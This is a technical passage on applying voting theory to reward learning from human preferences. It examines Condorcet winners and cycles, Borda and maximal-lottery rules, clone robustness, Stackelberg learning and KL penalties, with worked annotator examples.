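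Majoritarians can therefore recommend personalization as the better remedy. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's reward from a few choices by treating it as a combination of components that all users share. This removes the conflict when an answer affects only the person who asked. They also report the worry that such models narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, which is why some researchers want limits on personalization. Personalization also can't settle cases where many people have to share one answer, such as a public summary of a political dispute, or where the answer affects someone other than the user.

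For those cases, a majoritarian can borrow from constitutional democracies, which let majorities decide most questions but forbid some outcomes. Suppose A in the 51/49 example mocks the religion of the 49. A rule against demeaning answers would remove A before the vote, and B would then beat C by 100 to 0. The developer could use a Condorcet-consistent method to choose among the answers the rules permit. Such rules protect a minority from serious harm, but they don't help 49 annotators who only prefer a different style and lose on every prompt. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the developer lets the same annotators vote on them, the 51 will win that vote too.

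## How often there is no Condorcet winner, and what to select then

Condorcet consistency doesn't constrain which response a rule selects when no response beats all the others. A developer who adopts the criterion needs to know how often that happens and needs a second rule for those prompts. According to some probability theorems, a Condorcet winner becomes very unlikely as the number of candidate responses grows. Political elections nearly always have one, but neither finding carries over directly to annotators.

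### A winner above a cycle

A Condorcet cycle doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each entry in the table is the win rate of the response on the left against the one at the top.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

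Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, but y₄ beats all three. Because of the cycle, no reward model can rank every pair as the majority does. A reward model can still rank y₄ first, and a Condorcet-consistent rule has to select y₄.

The reverse does hold if there are no ties, because the absence of a winner then implies a cycle. Without a winner, every response is beaten by some other response, so we can keep moving from each response to one that beats it. Since the number of responses is finite, we must eventually return to one we have already visited. The share of prompts with a cycle is therefore at least as large as the share without a winner, and it can be much larger. A high rate of cycles is a problem for anyone who wants a reward model to reproduce every majority preference, but it may matter little to someone who only wants the winner.

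Checking every set of three responses is enough to detect cycles, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and the chain eventually returns to y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, those three already form a cycle. If y₁ beats y₃, dropping y₂ leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

### What the theorems prove

Liu and colleagues consider n responses and m annotators, each of whom ranks all the responses independently. In the simplest model, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ, and an annotator fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights:

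P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₙ) = λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λₙ) · λ₂/(λ₂ + … + λₙ) · … · λₙ₋₁/(λₙ₋₁ + λₙ).

If there are at least three annotators and all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

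n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators this is n^(−1/2), for five it is n^(−2/3), and for any even number it is 1/n. (Even panels do worse because a tie is not a win.)

The case of three annotators shows where the exponent comes from. A response y is the winner if no two annotators rank the same rival above it, so the three sets of rivals ranked above y can't overlap. Random sets chosen from n responses are likely to have no overlap only if each contains no more than about √n responses. The chance that one annotator ranks y among the top √n or so is about 1/√n, and the chance that all three do is about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that there is one is about n times this, or n^(−1/2).

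When every ranking is equally likely and there are three annotators, there is a Condorcet winner 94 percent of the time with three responses, 68 percent with ten, 26 percent with 100 and 9 percent with 1,000. Robert May (not the Kenneth May of the theorem on majority rule) proved in 1971 that the probability goes to zero as the number of responses grows, and Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate for odd numbers of annotators in 2022. Liu and colleagues extend the rate to unequal weights. They also show that the probability still goes to zero if some annotators have arbitrary rankings, provided that the others follow the Luce model and form more than half of the panel (by at least two annotators if its size is odd).

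### A small panel is not the population

These results hold the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* mistakenly reverses the two, reporting that cycles become nearly certain as the annotator pool grows. With unequal weights, adding annotators makes cycles less likely.

Under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers yᵢ to yⱼ is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards equal to log λ. If one response has a larger weight λ than every other, it is the Condorcet winner in the population, and the population has no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise from sampling noise when there are few annotators.

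Suppose one response has a weight of 2 and 999 others have a weight of 1. The population prefers the first response to each of the others by two to one. Yet with three randomly drawn annotators, that response has less than one chance in 1,000 of being the Condorcet winner, because each annotator will probably rank many of its 999 rivals above it. With 180 annotators, the probability is above 95 percent. Liu and colleagues find it surprising that the probability of a winner vanishes even when annotators tend to favour one response. This is less surprising given that a small panel can lack a Condorcet winner even when the population has one.

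The theorem is still relevant to developers, who often have only a few labels per pair. But it does not show that reward models are fundamentally unable to represent human preferences, because under the Luce model a reward model represents the population exactly.

Impartial culture is different because it assumes that annotators share no tendencies and that the population is evenly split on every pair. With three responses and a very large number of annotators, there is still no Condorcet winner about 9 percent of the time. If annotators agree that some responses are incoherent or false, those responses are unlikely to be in a cycle with good ones. The bounds on the weights exclude a similar case, in which a few good responses compete with an ever-growing number of much worse ones.

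Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of annotators is odd. Preferences are single-peaked if all responses can be placed on one line, such as from shortest to longest, and each annotator likes a response less the further it lies from their ideal in either direction. The median annotator's favourite then beats every other response. Against a longer response, the median annotator and everyone whose ideal is shorter prefer the median's favourite, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for shorter responses.

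The 51/49 example is single-peaked, with A, B and C in that order on the line. The 51 have their ideal at A and the 49 at B. Single-peakedness explains why A wins every head-to-head vote, but B still has the most points and wins under Borda's rule. Annotators who care about length, tone and accuracy at once may not fit on any single line, and then a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed.

Condorcet winners may still be common when disagreements are not one-dimensional. *Map of Elections* (2024) compares 480 artificial elections generated in different ways, of which 264 have a Condorcet winner. Nearly all the elections with candidates and voters scattered through a cube of 3, 5, 10 or 20 dimensions have one, but only one of the elections with uniformly random rankings does. In elections generated on circles and spheres, even the best-placed candidate tends to have relatively few victories.

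### What people have measured

Political elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) finds one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) finds none in 13 of 1,171 ranked-choice elections, or about 1 percent. These elections usually have few candidates and thousands of voters, and parties give voters a shared way to order the candidates.

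Condorcet winners are less common in other data. *BallotRank* also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.6 percent had a winner. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, which is closer to annotation than a mayoral election is. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a winner in 86 percent of a mixed collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. In another 8 percent, some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival, so ties explain more than half of the missing winners. Among the city rankings, only 37 percent had a winner, another 28 percent had an unbeaten option, and 35 percent had neither.

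In the same collection, Borda's rule usually selected the Condorcet winner when there was one. Its lowest rate was 77 percent, in the datasets of Formula 1 results.

Nobody appears to have published the corresponding figures for annotators judging text responses. The closest human evidence comes from *TASTE* (2026), in which designers judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. On every criterion, majority cycles occurred in no more than the 21.1 percent of cases expected from random rankings. With 80 cases per criterion, the difference was too small to be significant on its own for five of them, but the pattern across criteria points to some shared ordering. *TASTE* also treats the absence of extra cycles as evidence against opposed factions. That inference is weak. If two blocs of unequal size each have one ranking, the majority always follows the larger bloc, as in the 51/49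 example, so there is never a cycle.

Cycles reported for language model responses often involve artificial judges. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt and found cycles for 57 percent of the prompts. Their five "annotators" were reward models trained on human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each model agreed with the human scores in only 59 to 78 percent of validation comparisons, so some cycles may come from errors. Cycles were still far less common than they would be with five random rankings of 20 responses, which almost always produce one. The 57 percent also counts cycles anywhere among the 20 responses, so many of these prompts may have a Condorcet winner.

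A single AI judge can also have cyclic preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures the share of instructions on which one language model prefers the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A Condorcet cycle among annotators, by contrast, can arise even when each annotator is consistent. Replacing annotators with one AI judge may therefore remove the cycles caused by disagreement but introduce new ones caused by the judge's own inconsistency.

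Sampling noise makes the human rate hard to measure. In the earlier 51/49 example, drawing a different annotator for each pair produces a cycle in the labels 25 percent of the time, although the population has none. Identifying the majority on a single 55/45 pair with 95 percent probability takes about 270 labels. Twenty responses form 190 pairs, so a developer would need more than 50,000 labels for one prompt if every pair were split 55/45.

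The reward model's features also affect how many cycles it has to fit. The differences in reward around any three responses add up to zero, so rewards can fit the win rates only if their log-odds also add up to zero. In a cycle with three win rates of two thirds, the log-odds add up to 3 · log 2, or about 2.08. A crude model whose features don't distinguish two of the responses avoids this conflict, but it loses the information about which of the two people prefer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's avoidable loss into this lost information and the inconsistency in the preferences. In its tests on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, finer features reduced the lost information and increased the inconsistency. That inconsistency isn't a count of cycles, since no rewards fit the 51/49 example even though it has no cycle.

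### Three responses, each beaten by another

Suppose the win rates for three responses are

P(1 ≻ 2) = 0.60, P(2 ≻ 3) = 0.55, P(3 ≻ 1) = 0.70.

Consistent annotators can produce these figures. For example, 30 of 100 could rank 1 over 2 over 3, 25 could rank 2 over 3 over 1, 30 could rank 3 over 1 over 2, and 15 could rank 3 over 2 over 1.

Each response wins one contest and loses one, so the Copeland rule declares a three-way tie. A reward model trained on majority labels would give all three the same reward, and RLHF would leave their relative probabilities unchanged from the starting model. Borda's rule selects 3, whose average win rate against the other two is 0.575, compared with 0.475 for response 2 and 0.45 for response 1. Minimax also selects 3, because response 3's only defeat, by 55 to 45, is the narrowest of the three. Kemeny's rule selects 3 as well, because the ranking 3, 1, 2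 matches 175 of the 300 individual judgments, more than any other ranking.

The maximal lottery, the mixture that no other distribution beats on average, follows from the margins. Response 1 leads 2 by 0.20, response 2 leads 3 by 0.10, and response 3 leads 1 by 0.40. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities, the lottery must break even against each response:

- against 1: 0.40 · p₃ = 0.20 · p₂
- against 2: 0.20 · p₁ = 0.10 · p₃
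- against 3: 0.10 · p₂ = 0.40 · p₁

The solution is p₁ = 1/7, p₂ = 4/7 and p₃ = 2/7, so the lottery is most likely to select response 2, which none of the other rules selects. Response 2 does well because only response 1 beats it, and the lottery rarely selects response 1 because it loses heavily to response 3.

An awkward consequence is that a model trained with NLHF can give a response less often because more annotators prefer it to another. If response 3 beat response 1 by 85 to 15 instead of 70 to 30, and the other win rates stayed the same, the probability of response 3 would fall from 29 to 20 percent, while that of response 2 would rise from 57 to 70 percent.

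Missing comparisons can matter even more for a standard reward model. Pásztor and colleagues point out that if annotators compare only two of the three pairs in a cycle, the missing pair determines which response ranks first. Here, response 1 ranks first if the missing pair is 3 and 1, response 2 if it is 1 and 2, and response 3 if it is 2 and 3.

### The Smith set

Even when there is a cycle, it may be possible to rule out some responses. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. In the three-response cycle, it contains all three, but it would exclude a fourth response that lost to each of them. A rule is Smith consistent if it selects only from this set, or, for a trained model, if the model gives no probability to responses outside it. Smith consistency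 implies Condorcet consistency and extends it to prompts without a Condorcet winner.

When there are no ties, NLHF without a KL penalty has this property. Shi and colleagues ask which other payoffs Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) do. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the exact condition is

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t < ½.

The first part is new and requires a win to score exactly as far above a tie as the corresponding defeat scores below it. The second part repeats the requirement that a loss score less than a tie. The win rate and the log-odds satisfy both parts. The squared win rate fails the first, although it is still Condorcet consistent.

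Squaring the payoffs can lead the trained model to give answers from outside the Smith set. In one example, six responses form two groups of three. Each group is a cycle with win rates of two thirds, and every response in the first group beats every response in the second by 51 to 49, so the Smith set is the first group. With squared payoffs, the game has an equilibrium in which the trained model gives 23 percent of its answers from the second group. Squaring makes a large win add more to the payoff than an equally large defeat takes away, and responses in the second group have large wins against one another. An error in a preference model can distort the payoffs in a similar way, which is why Shi and colleagues want the model's estimates for the two orders of a pair to add up to 100 percent.

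Smith consistency is a weak requirement that can allow responses no one should select. Suppose three annotators give the rankings W > X > Y > Z, X > Y > Z > W, and Y > Z > W > X. Majorities prefer W to X, X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to W, so all four responses are in the Smith set. Z is in the set only because it beats W, even though all three annotators prefer Y to Z. The maximal lottery gives W, X and Y a probability of one third each and Z a probability of zero. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to show that an NLHF equilibrium can give zero probability to some responses in the Smith set.

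The Smith set can also be too large to narrow the choice. Liu and colleagues note that if the direction of every majority were random and there were enough responses, a single cycle would very probably include them all. Smith consistency would then exclude none of them.

### Answering in sequence

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomizing by training a model to give a first answer and then revise it. They call the method Stackelberg learning, after a type of game in which one player moves first. The Leader gives a response, and the Follower sees it before replying with another. The Leader tries to maximize the probability that annotators prefer its response to the Follower's, while the Follower tries to minimize it. Without KL penalties, the Leader therefore selects

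the y that maximizes min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′).

In NLHF, the opponent chooses without seeing the model's response, so randomizing among responses can protect the model from being beaten. In the Leader-Follower game, the Follower sees the Leader's response before choosing, so the Leader gains nothing by randomizing.

In the three-response cycle, the worst win rates are 0.30 for response 1, 0.40 for response 2 and 0.45 for response 3. The Leader selects 3, as minimax does. The Follower replies with 2, which beats 3. If the user asks for more revisions, the Follower replies with 1, which beats 2, and then returns to 3.

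A user whose favourite is response 1 would be certain to see it within three answers, compared with a 37 percent chance in three independent draws from the maximal lottery. But this advantage depends on the cycle. In the 51/49 example, the Leader selects A and the Follower can do no better than repeat A, so a user who prefers B would never get it by asking again. Even in a cycle, each revision isn't necessarily progress, because a majority prefers each new answer to the previous one, yet the user is back at the first answer after three revisions.

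Pásztor and colleagues trained one language model for both roles by using two prompts, the second of which asks it to improve the previous answer. In a test with a small model, the Leader's answers were about as good as those of a model trained with NLHF, beating them 50.3 percent of the time. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5 percent of the time and the NLHF model's 59.4 percent of the time. The same five learned reward models supplied the training signal and judged the answers, so these results show that the optimization worked, not that people preferred the answers.

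In an 8-billion-parameter model, revision raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge, from 35.0 to 44.6 percent. But accuracy on a test of following checkable instructions fell from 71.7 to 61.9 percent. The untrained model was also less accurate when asked to revise, so the longer prompt may be part of the cause.

### Whether silence counts against the criterion

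Condorcet consistency applies only when there is a Condorcet winner, so a case without one can't refute it. But cycles do show that the principle behind it, that the majority should prevail in every pair, is incomplete. A cycle makes this principle impossible to follow, so the developer needs some other reason to decide which majority to overrule.

A small change to the 51/49 example leaves it with no Condorcet winner. Suppose two of the 51 move C from last place to first. Now 51 annotators prefer A to B, 98 prefer B to C, and 51 prefer C to A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Copeland rule ties all three. Minimax and Kemeny's rule tie A and B, while Borda's rule selects B with 147 points to A's 100. The maximal lottery selects A with 96 percent probability and B and C with 2 percent each.

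One simple way to complete the criterion, proposed by the economist Duncan Black, is to select the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Under this rule, a change in two annotators' opinions of C would be enough to switch the selection from A to B. A developer who adopted the Condorcet criterion to keep C out of that choice would find this hard to accept. The maximal lottery handles the change much better, but its probabilities can also jump. In the three-response cycle, if the win rate of 2 over 3 fell from 0.55 to just above one half, the lottery would select 3 with a probability of about one third. If the win rate then fell just below one half, 3 would become the Condorcet winner and the lottery would select it with certainty. Borda's rule and minimax would select 3 throughout.

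Most of these fallback rules use the size of the majorities, which Condorcet consistency ignores when there is a winner. Its defenders must explain this difference, and they can consistently reply that any choice in a cycle overrules some majority, so it is reasonable to overrule a narrow one, whereas selecting B in the original 51/49 example overrules a majority unnecessarily. This will not persuade someone who thinks a margin of two annotators is too small to decide the matter, but that objection applies with or without cycles.

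How often the Condorcet criterion determines the choice depends on whose majorities the developer uses. If three annotators rank hundreds of responses, their votes will often have no Condorcet winner, and the fallback rule may select the response for more prompts than the criterion does. If a preference model estimates win rates among a large population with some shared standards, Condorcet winners may be common, and the fallback rule would matter much less.

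## Candidate responses are sampled, not nominated

Condorcet's and Borda's criteria both start from a set of candidates. In an election, nominations fix that set before anyone votes. In training, the developer samples it from a language model, and sampling again for the same prompt would produce different texts. Borda scores depend on how often each kind of response appears in the sample. The Condorcet winner does not depend on these frequencies, but adding a single new response can take away its status.

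### How a training run differs from an election

The table follows Dai and Fleisig, who compare the assumptions of voting theory with those of training on comparisons.

| | Voting theory | Training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an endless space of texts |
| Votes | Often a full ranking from every voter | Comparisons of a few options by each annotator |
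| Result | One winner or a short list of winners | A reward for any response, including new ones |
| Test of success | Axioms or distortion | Performance across all possible prompts and responses |

Training also produces a distribution over responses, not a single decision. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what the alternatives are. They could be the few responses that annotators see, all possible responses, probability distributions over responses, or even all possible settings of the network's parameters, although they consider that last option intractable. A Condorcet winner in one of these sets need not correspond to a winner in another.

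According to Halpern and colleagues, a preference model has to generalize from labelled responses to new ones, from the developer's prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. Pollsters also face the third problem, but elections don't involve the first two, because nobody has to infer how voters would have ranked a candidate who didn't stand.

### The two percent that decides between A and B

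In the 51/49 example, Borda's choice between A and B depends only on D(C), the share of sampled candidates that are C. Against A, A scores 50 percent (a tie with itself) and B scores 49. Against B, A scores 51 and B scores 50. Against C, A scores 51 and B scores 100. Therefore

Borda(B) − Borda(A) = 0.49 · D(C) − 0.01 · (1 − D(C)) = 0.5 · D(C) − 0.01,

and B has the higher score exactly when C makes up more than 2 percent of the sample.

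Suppose a developer samples 100 responses and gets 50 copies of A, 49 of B and one of C. A has a higher Borda score than B. If the developer adds two paraphrases of C, C's share rises to 2.9 percent and B overtakes A, although no annotator has changed their mind. The extra paraphrases could come from a different starting model, or from a vendor who includes weak answers for contrast.

Shirali and colleagues stress that the dependence on D remains even with unlimited data and every response covered. In their survey on electric vehicles, moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

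A defender of Borda's rule can reply that frequency matters because, if the model often answers C, a response that does well against C improves on what users would otherwise get. This defence is reasonable when the candidates come from the model that the developer is about to train. But training changes how often the model gives each answer, so the frequencies soon go out of date.

Suppose the developer trains in rounds, each time starting from the latest model and collecting comparisons of its responses. Early rounds favour B and make C rarer. Once C falls below 2 percent, A scores higher than B and starts to gain on it. A gains slowly, because a majority of 51 to 49 corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.04. With exact fitting and enough rounds, though, repeated Borda scoring would end at the Condorcet winner.

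### When two responses count as one

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as a group of options that every voter ranks next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them doesn't change whether an option outside the group wins, or which one does. In the 51/49 example, B and C are clones. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. Any rule that follows the majority between two options and is independent of clones must therefore select A, which gives defenders of Condorcet consistency another argument.

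The strength of this argument, like that of the independence argument, depends on what C is. Tideman's definition uses only rankings, so C counts as a clone of B whether it is a paraphrase of B or a rude answer that the 51 find far worse.

Paraphrases are common in training data. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings of each answer in the sample then depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered responses as on what annotators prefer.

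Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define clones by similarity of content. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text). A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of candidates and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

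- gives the two responses rewards that differ by at most δ, and
- changes the reward of every existing response by at most δ.

This is stricter than the requirement in voting theory, because the whole reward function, not only the winner, has to stay nearly the same. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on squared rewards isn't robust. The paraphrases of C show why, because each one counts as a separate opponent in the average win rate.

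### Giving crowded responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how distinctive it is. Let S be the space of possible responses, and let w(y) be the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. The weighted loss is

L(r) = − Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs of candidates. At the minimum,

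Σ w(z) · P(y ≻ z) = λ · r(y) + Σ w(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) ), with both sums over z.

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the rewards follow a Borda score in which the weights w replace the sampling frequencies D.

In one illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, S is a square with sides of length 1, and candidates at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy 0.1 away from one of the 0.375 candidates gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the other two candidates with 0.34 and 0.24. If every candidate counted equally, the original would have had a third of the weight alone and the pair would have half. As the copy moves closer to the original, the pair's combined weight approaches 0.375.

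However, B still outscores A in the 51/49 example when more than 2 percent of S lies closest to C, and that share depends on how the developer defines S. Suppose length is the only feature, and A, B and C have 300, 200 and 100 words. The responses closest to C are those with fewer than 150 words. If S contains lengths up to 400 words, they make up 37.5 percent of it and B wins. If S extends to 10,000 words, they make up 1.5 percent and A wins.

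The weights also depend on the embedding and the distance measure. Halpern and colleagues describe the guarantee as relative to a fixed geometry. The developer no longer has to find duplicates, but has to specify when two responses are close. The proof assumes that each annotator's rewards change gradually with distance, so annotators split almost evenly between very similar responses. If everyone notices that C is a slightly clumsier B, as in the 51/49 example, this assumption fails.

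Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and made all the judgments, playing three types of annotator who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put art first. With the weighted fit, adding the near-copies hardly changed the averages, and other choices of S gave similar results. The test shows that the problem can occur outside a constructed profile, but they don't claim that it shows how common the problem is.

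The theory also assumes that every pair of responses is compared many times, but in practice each sampled response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first clustering similar responses into "meta-alternatives" and pooling their labels.

### Whether Condorcet consistency avoids the problem

Condorcet consistency has no 2 percent threshold, because a Condorcet winner doesn't depend on how often each response is sampled. A beats B and C by 51 to 49 whether C makes up 1 percent of the sample or 90 percent. Fitting rewards to majority labels keeps this property. With unequal sampling, the fit ranks responses by the share of the sample that they beat, counting a response's tie with itself as half. If D(y) is the share of the sample made up of response y, a Condorcet winner v scores 1 − D(v)/2. Any other response y scores at most 1 − D(v) − D(y)/2, which is always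 lower.

Frequency still matters indirectly, because a rare response may not be among the candidates. Suppose the starting model answers A 10 percent of the time and B and C 45 percent each, and the developer draws four candidates. A will be missing from 66 percent of draws, so selecting the Condorcet winner of each draw would produce A 34 percent of the time, B 62 percent and C 4 percent.

Drawing more candidates makes A more likely to appear, but it also adds rivals, and A is no longer the Condorcet winner if even one of them beats it by 51 to 49. Such a rival probably exists among all possible texts, but if it comes up once in a million samples, the developer will almost certainly never see it. A response is therefore a Condorcet winner only relative to a list of candidates, and for a language model that list depends partly on chance.

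The rival can even be a paraphrase of A. Suppose the developer samples a new wording, A′. Two of the 51 annotators who prefer A to B dislike the new wording slightly and rank it just below B. The other 98 annotators all rank A and A′ next to each other, with 51 preferring A′ and 47 preferring A. Now A beats B, B beats A′, and A′ beats A, each by 51 to 49, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery, which gave A all the probability, now gives A, A′ and B a third each.

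An exact copy of A couldn't cause this. It would tie with A and have the same margin as A against every other response. The two would share A's original probability, and since how they split it wouldn't affect any comparison, the rest of the lottery would stay the same. Halpern and colleagues note that this invariance fails for approximate copies, however close they are. Even if A′ had beaten B by the same margin as A does, a tiny preference for the new wording would have moved all of A's probability to A′, though that change would be harmless because users would still get the same answer.

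Delemazure (2026) proves a more general limit in *Independence of Approximate Clones*. Two options are approximate clones if all but a small share of annotators rank them next to each other. Independence of approximate clones requires that if one of the two wins and the developer removes it, the other wins. Every rule that follows the majority when choosing between two options violates this requirement, however small the share. For example, suppose 50 annotators rank X over Y over Z, 50 rank Z over Y over X, and one ranks X over Z over Y. X is the Condorcet winner, and only one annotator in 101 separates X from Y. But if the developer removes X, Z beats Y by 51 to 50.

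Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones must be removable without changing the result. Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy it whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because that response still wins after a losing one is removed. This doesn't help a developer who keeps adding candidates. Real data are more reassuring than the theorem. In Scottish elections, skating competitions and small groups judging statements written by a language model, the closer two options were to perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the result.

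### A tolerance for small differences

A tolerance could stop a paraphrase from displacing A over a trivial difference. Dai and Fleisig build one into their axioms for reward models, because small preferences may matter less than differences above some margin ε. They assume that each annotator's utility uᵢ is a linear function of a response's features. Each axiom requires the learned reward to satisfy r(y) − r(z) > ε under a different condition:

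- Unanimity applies if uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z) > ε for every annotator.
- Condorcet consistency applies if the mean of uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z) over the population is above ε.
- Consistency applies if the rewards learned from every sufficiently large subset of annotators rank y above z by more than ε.

The axioms cover responses and annotators that do not appear in the training data, so they suit open-ended text better than the classical versions do. But because the second axiom compares averages, it can contradict the classical criterion. In the first of the two populations with the 51/49 rankings, B's average welfare is 0.44 higher than A's. With any tolerance below 0.44, the axiom therefore requires the reward model to rank B above A, the classical Condorcet winner. No method can guarantee this ranking from anonymous comparisons.

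Under the classical majority criterion, an option that most voters rank first must win. Dai and Fleisig also think this criterion has no clear equivalent for reward models, because training no longer aims to choose a single winner. Every classically Condorcet-consistent rule meets the criterion, so their version of Condorcet consistency gives up the part that defenders of the idea care about most.

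A tolerance closer to Condorcet's idea would apply to win rates. A response could count as acceptable if no more than 51 percent of annotators prefer any other response to it. A would then remain acceptable when A′ is added, since exactly 51 percent prefer A′ to A. But B would be acceptable too, since A beats it by the same margin. A tolerance wide enough to keep A acceptable alongside a narrowly preferred paraphrase also removes the reason for choosing A over B.

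### Voting on answers instead of texts

The developer could instead group responses that give the same answer in different words and look for a group that beats every other group. The win rate of group K over group L would be

P(K ≻ L) = E[ P(y ≻ z) ], where y comes from K and z from L.

Extra paraphrases of C would then add nothing, because they all belong to one group.

Grouping A with A′ works less well. A beats B with 51 percent and A′ gets only 49 percent against B, so the group beats B only if A is sampled more often than A′. The result again depends on sampling frequencies, which the Condorcet criterion had made irrelevant. This can't happen if the majority prefers the same group whichever wordings are compared, but when the split is as close as 51 to 49, small differences in wording can easily reverse the majority.

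Someone also has to decide which responses count as the same answer. A developer who treats A and B as two versions of one answer removes the choice between them from the vote. In a reward model, this grouping is implicit in the features it uses. In the experiments in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, the total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The paper also shows that training the features and the reward together isn't guaranteed to find that level. Even if it were, the level that best predicts labels need not match people's judgments about which responses give the same answer.

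### Voting on whole models

Developers release a model, not a list of responses, so they could apply the criterion to models. Halpern and colleagues define the win rate of one model over another, P(π ≻ π′), by averaging over prompts and over both models' responses. A model is then a Condorcet winner if its win rate against every other model is above one half.

This adds little if the alternatives include every possible model. A model beats all others exactly when it always gives each prompt's Condorcet winner. If even one prompt has no Condorcet winner, a rival could copy the model on every other prompt and at least tie with it on that one, so no model beats all others.

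With a short list of models, averaging over prompts matters more because the size of each majority counts. Suppose half of the prompts resemble the 51/49 example, with model M answering A and model N answering B. On the other half, annotators prefer N's answer by 60 to 40. N then wins 54.5 percent of all comparisons, although M has the majority on half of the prompts. M would win overall only if more than about 91 percent of the test prompts were of the first kind. A short list of models avoids the problem of sampled responses, but the result depends on how the developer samples prompts.

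Averaging comparisons can also give a different result from letting each annotator vote on the models. In the earlier example of Anscombe's paradox, each of three prompts had a 60 to 40 majority, and 60 annotators were in the minority on two of the three. A model that always gives the majority's response wins 60 percent of individual comparisons against one that always gives the minority's. But if each annotator votes for the model that gives their preferred response more often, the second model wins by 60 to 40. These votes produce no Condorcet winner among the models, even though every prompt has one, because any model that gives a minority response loses to an otherwise identical model that gives the majority's response on that prompt.

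### What the KL penalty does to the guarantee

Without a KL penalty, a model trained with NLHF wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. If training penalizes both players by τ times their KL divergence from the starting model π₀, the equilibrium π* guarantees only that, for every π′,

P( π* ≻ π′ ) ≥ ½ + τ · [ KL( π* ‖ π₀ ) − KL( π′ ‖ π₀ ) ].

The trained model still wins at least half the time against any model that is no further from the starting model, but a more distant model can beat it. In the 51/49 example with τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a model that always answers A would beat the equilibrium in 50.5 percent of comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting model is 1.10, compared with 0.28 for the equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues report that NLHF's distortion guarantee is likewise relative to the best model that is no further from the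 starting model.

RLHF's KL penalty has an advantage when one answer has many wordings. If the wordings all have the same reward, exact training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the answer's total probability depends on its total starting probability and not on the number of wordings. The entropy bonus proposed for preference matching ignores starting probabilities, so an answer with ten wordings would get ten times the probability of an equally rewarded answer with one.

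The penalty also makes it much harder to select a particular text than a particular answer. Suppose the starting model gives answer A, in some wording, 30 percent of the time. A model that always gives A, with the relative frequencies of its wordings unchanged, has a KL divergence from the starting model of log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. A model that always uses one wording with a starting probability of one in a billion has a divergence of about 20.7. At the same τ, the majority would have to prefer that exact wording far more strongly to outweigh the penalty, so a penalized model is unlikely to converge to a Condorcet winner that is a single text.
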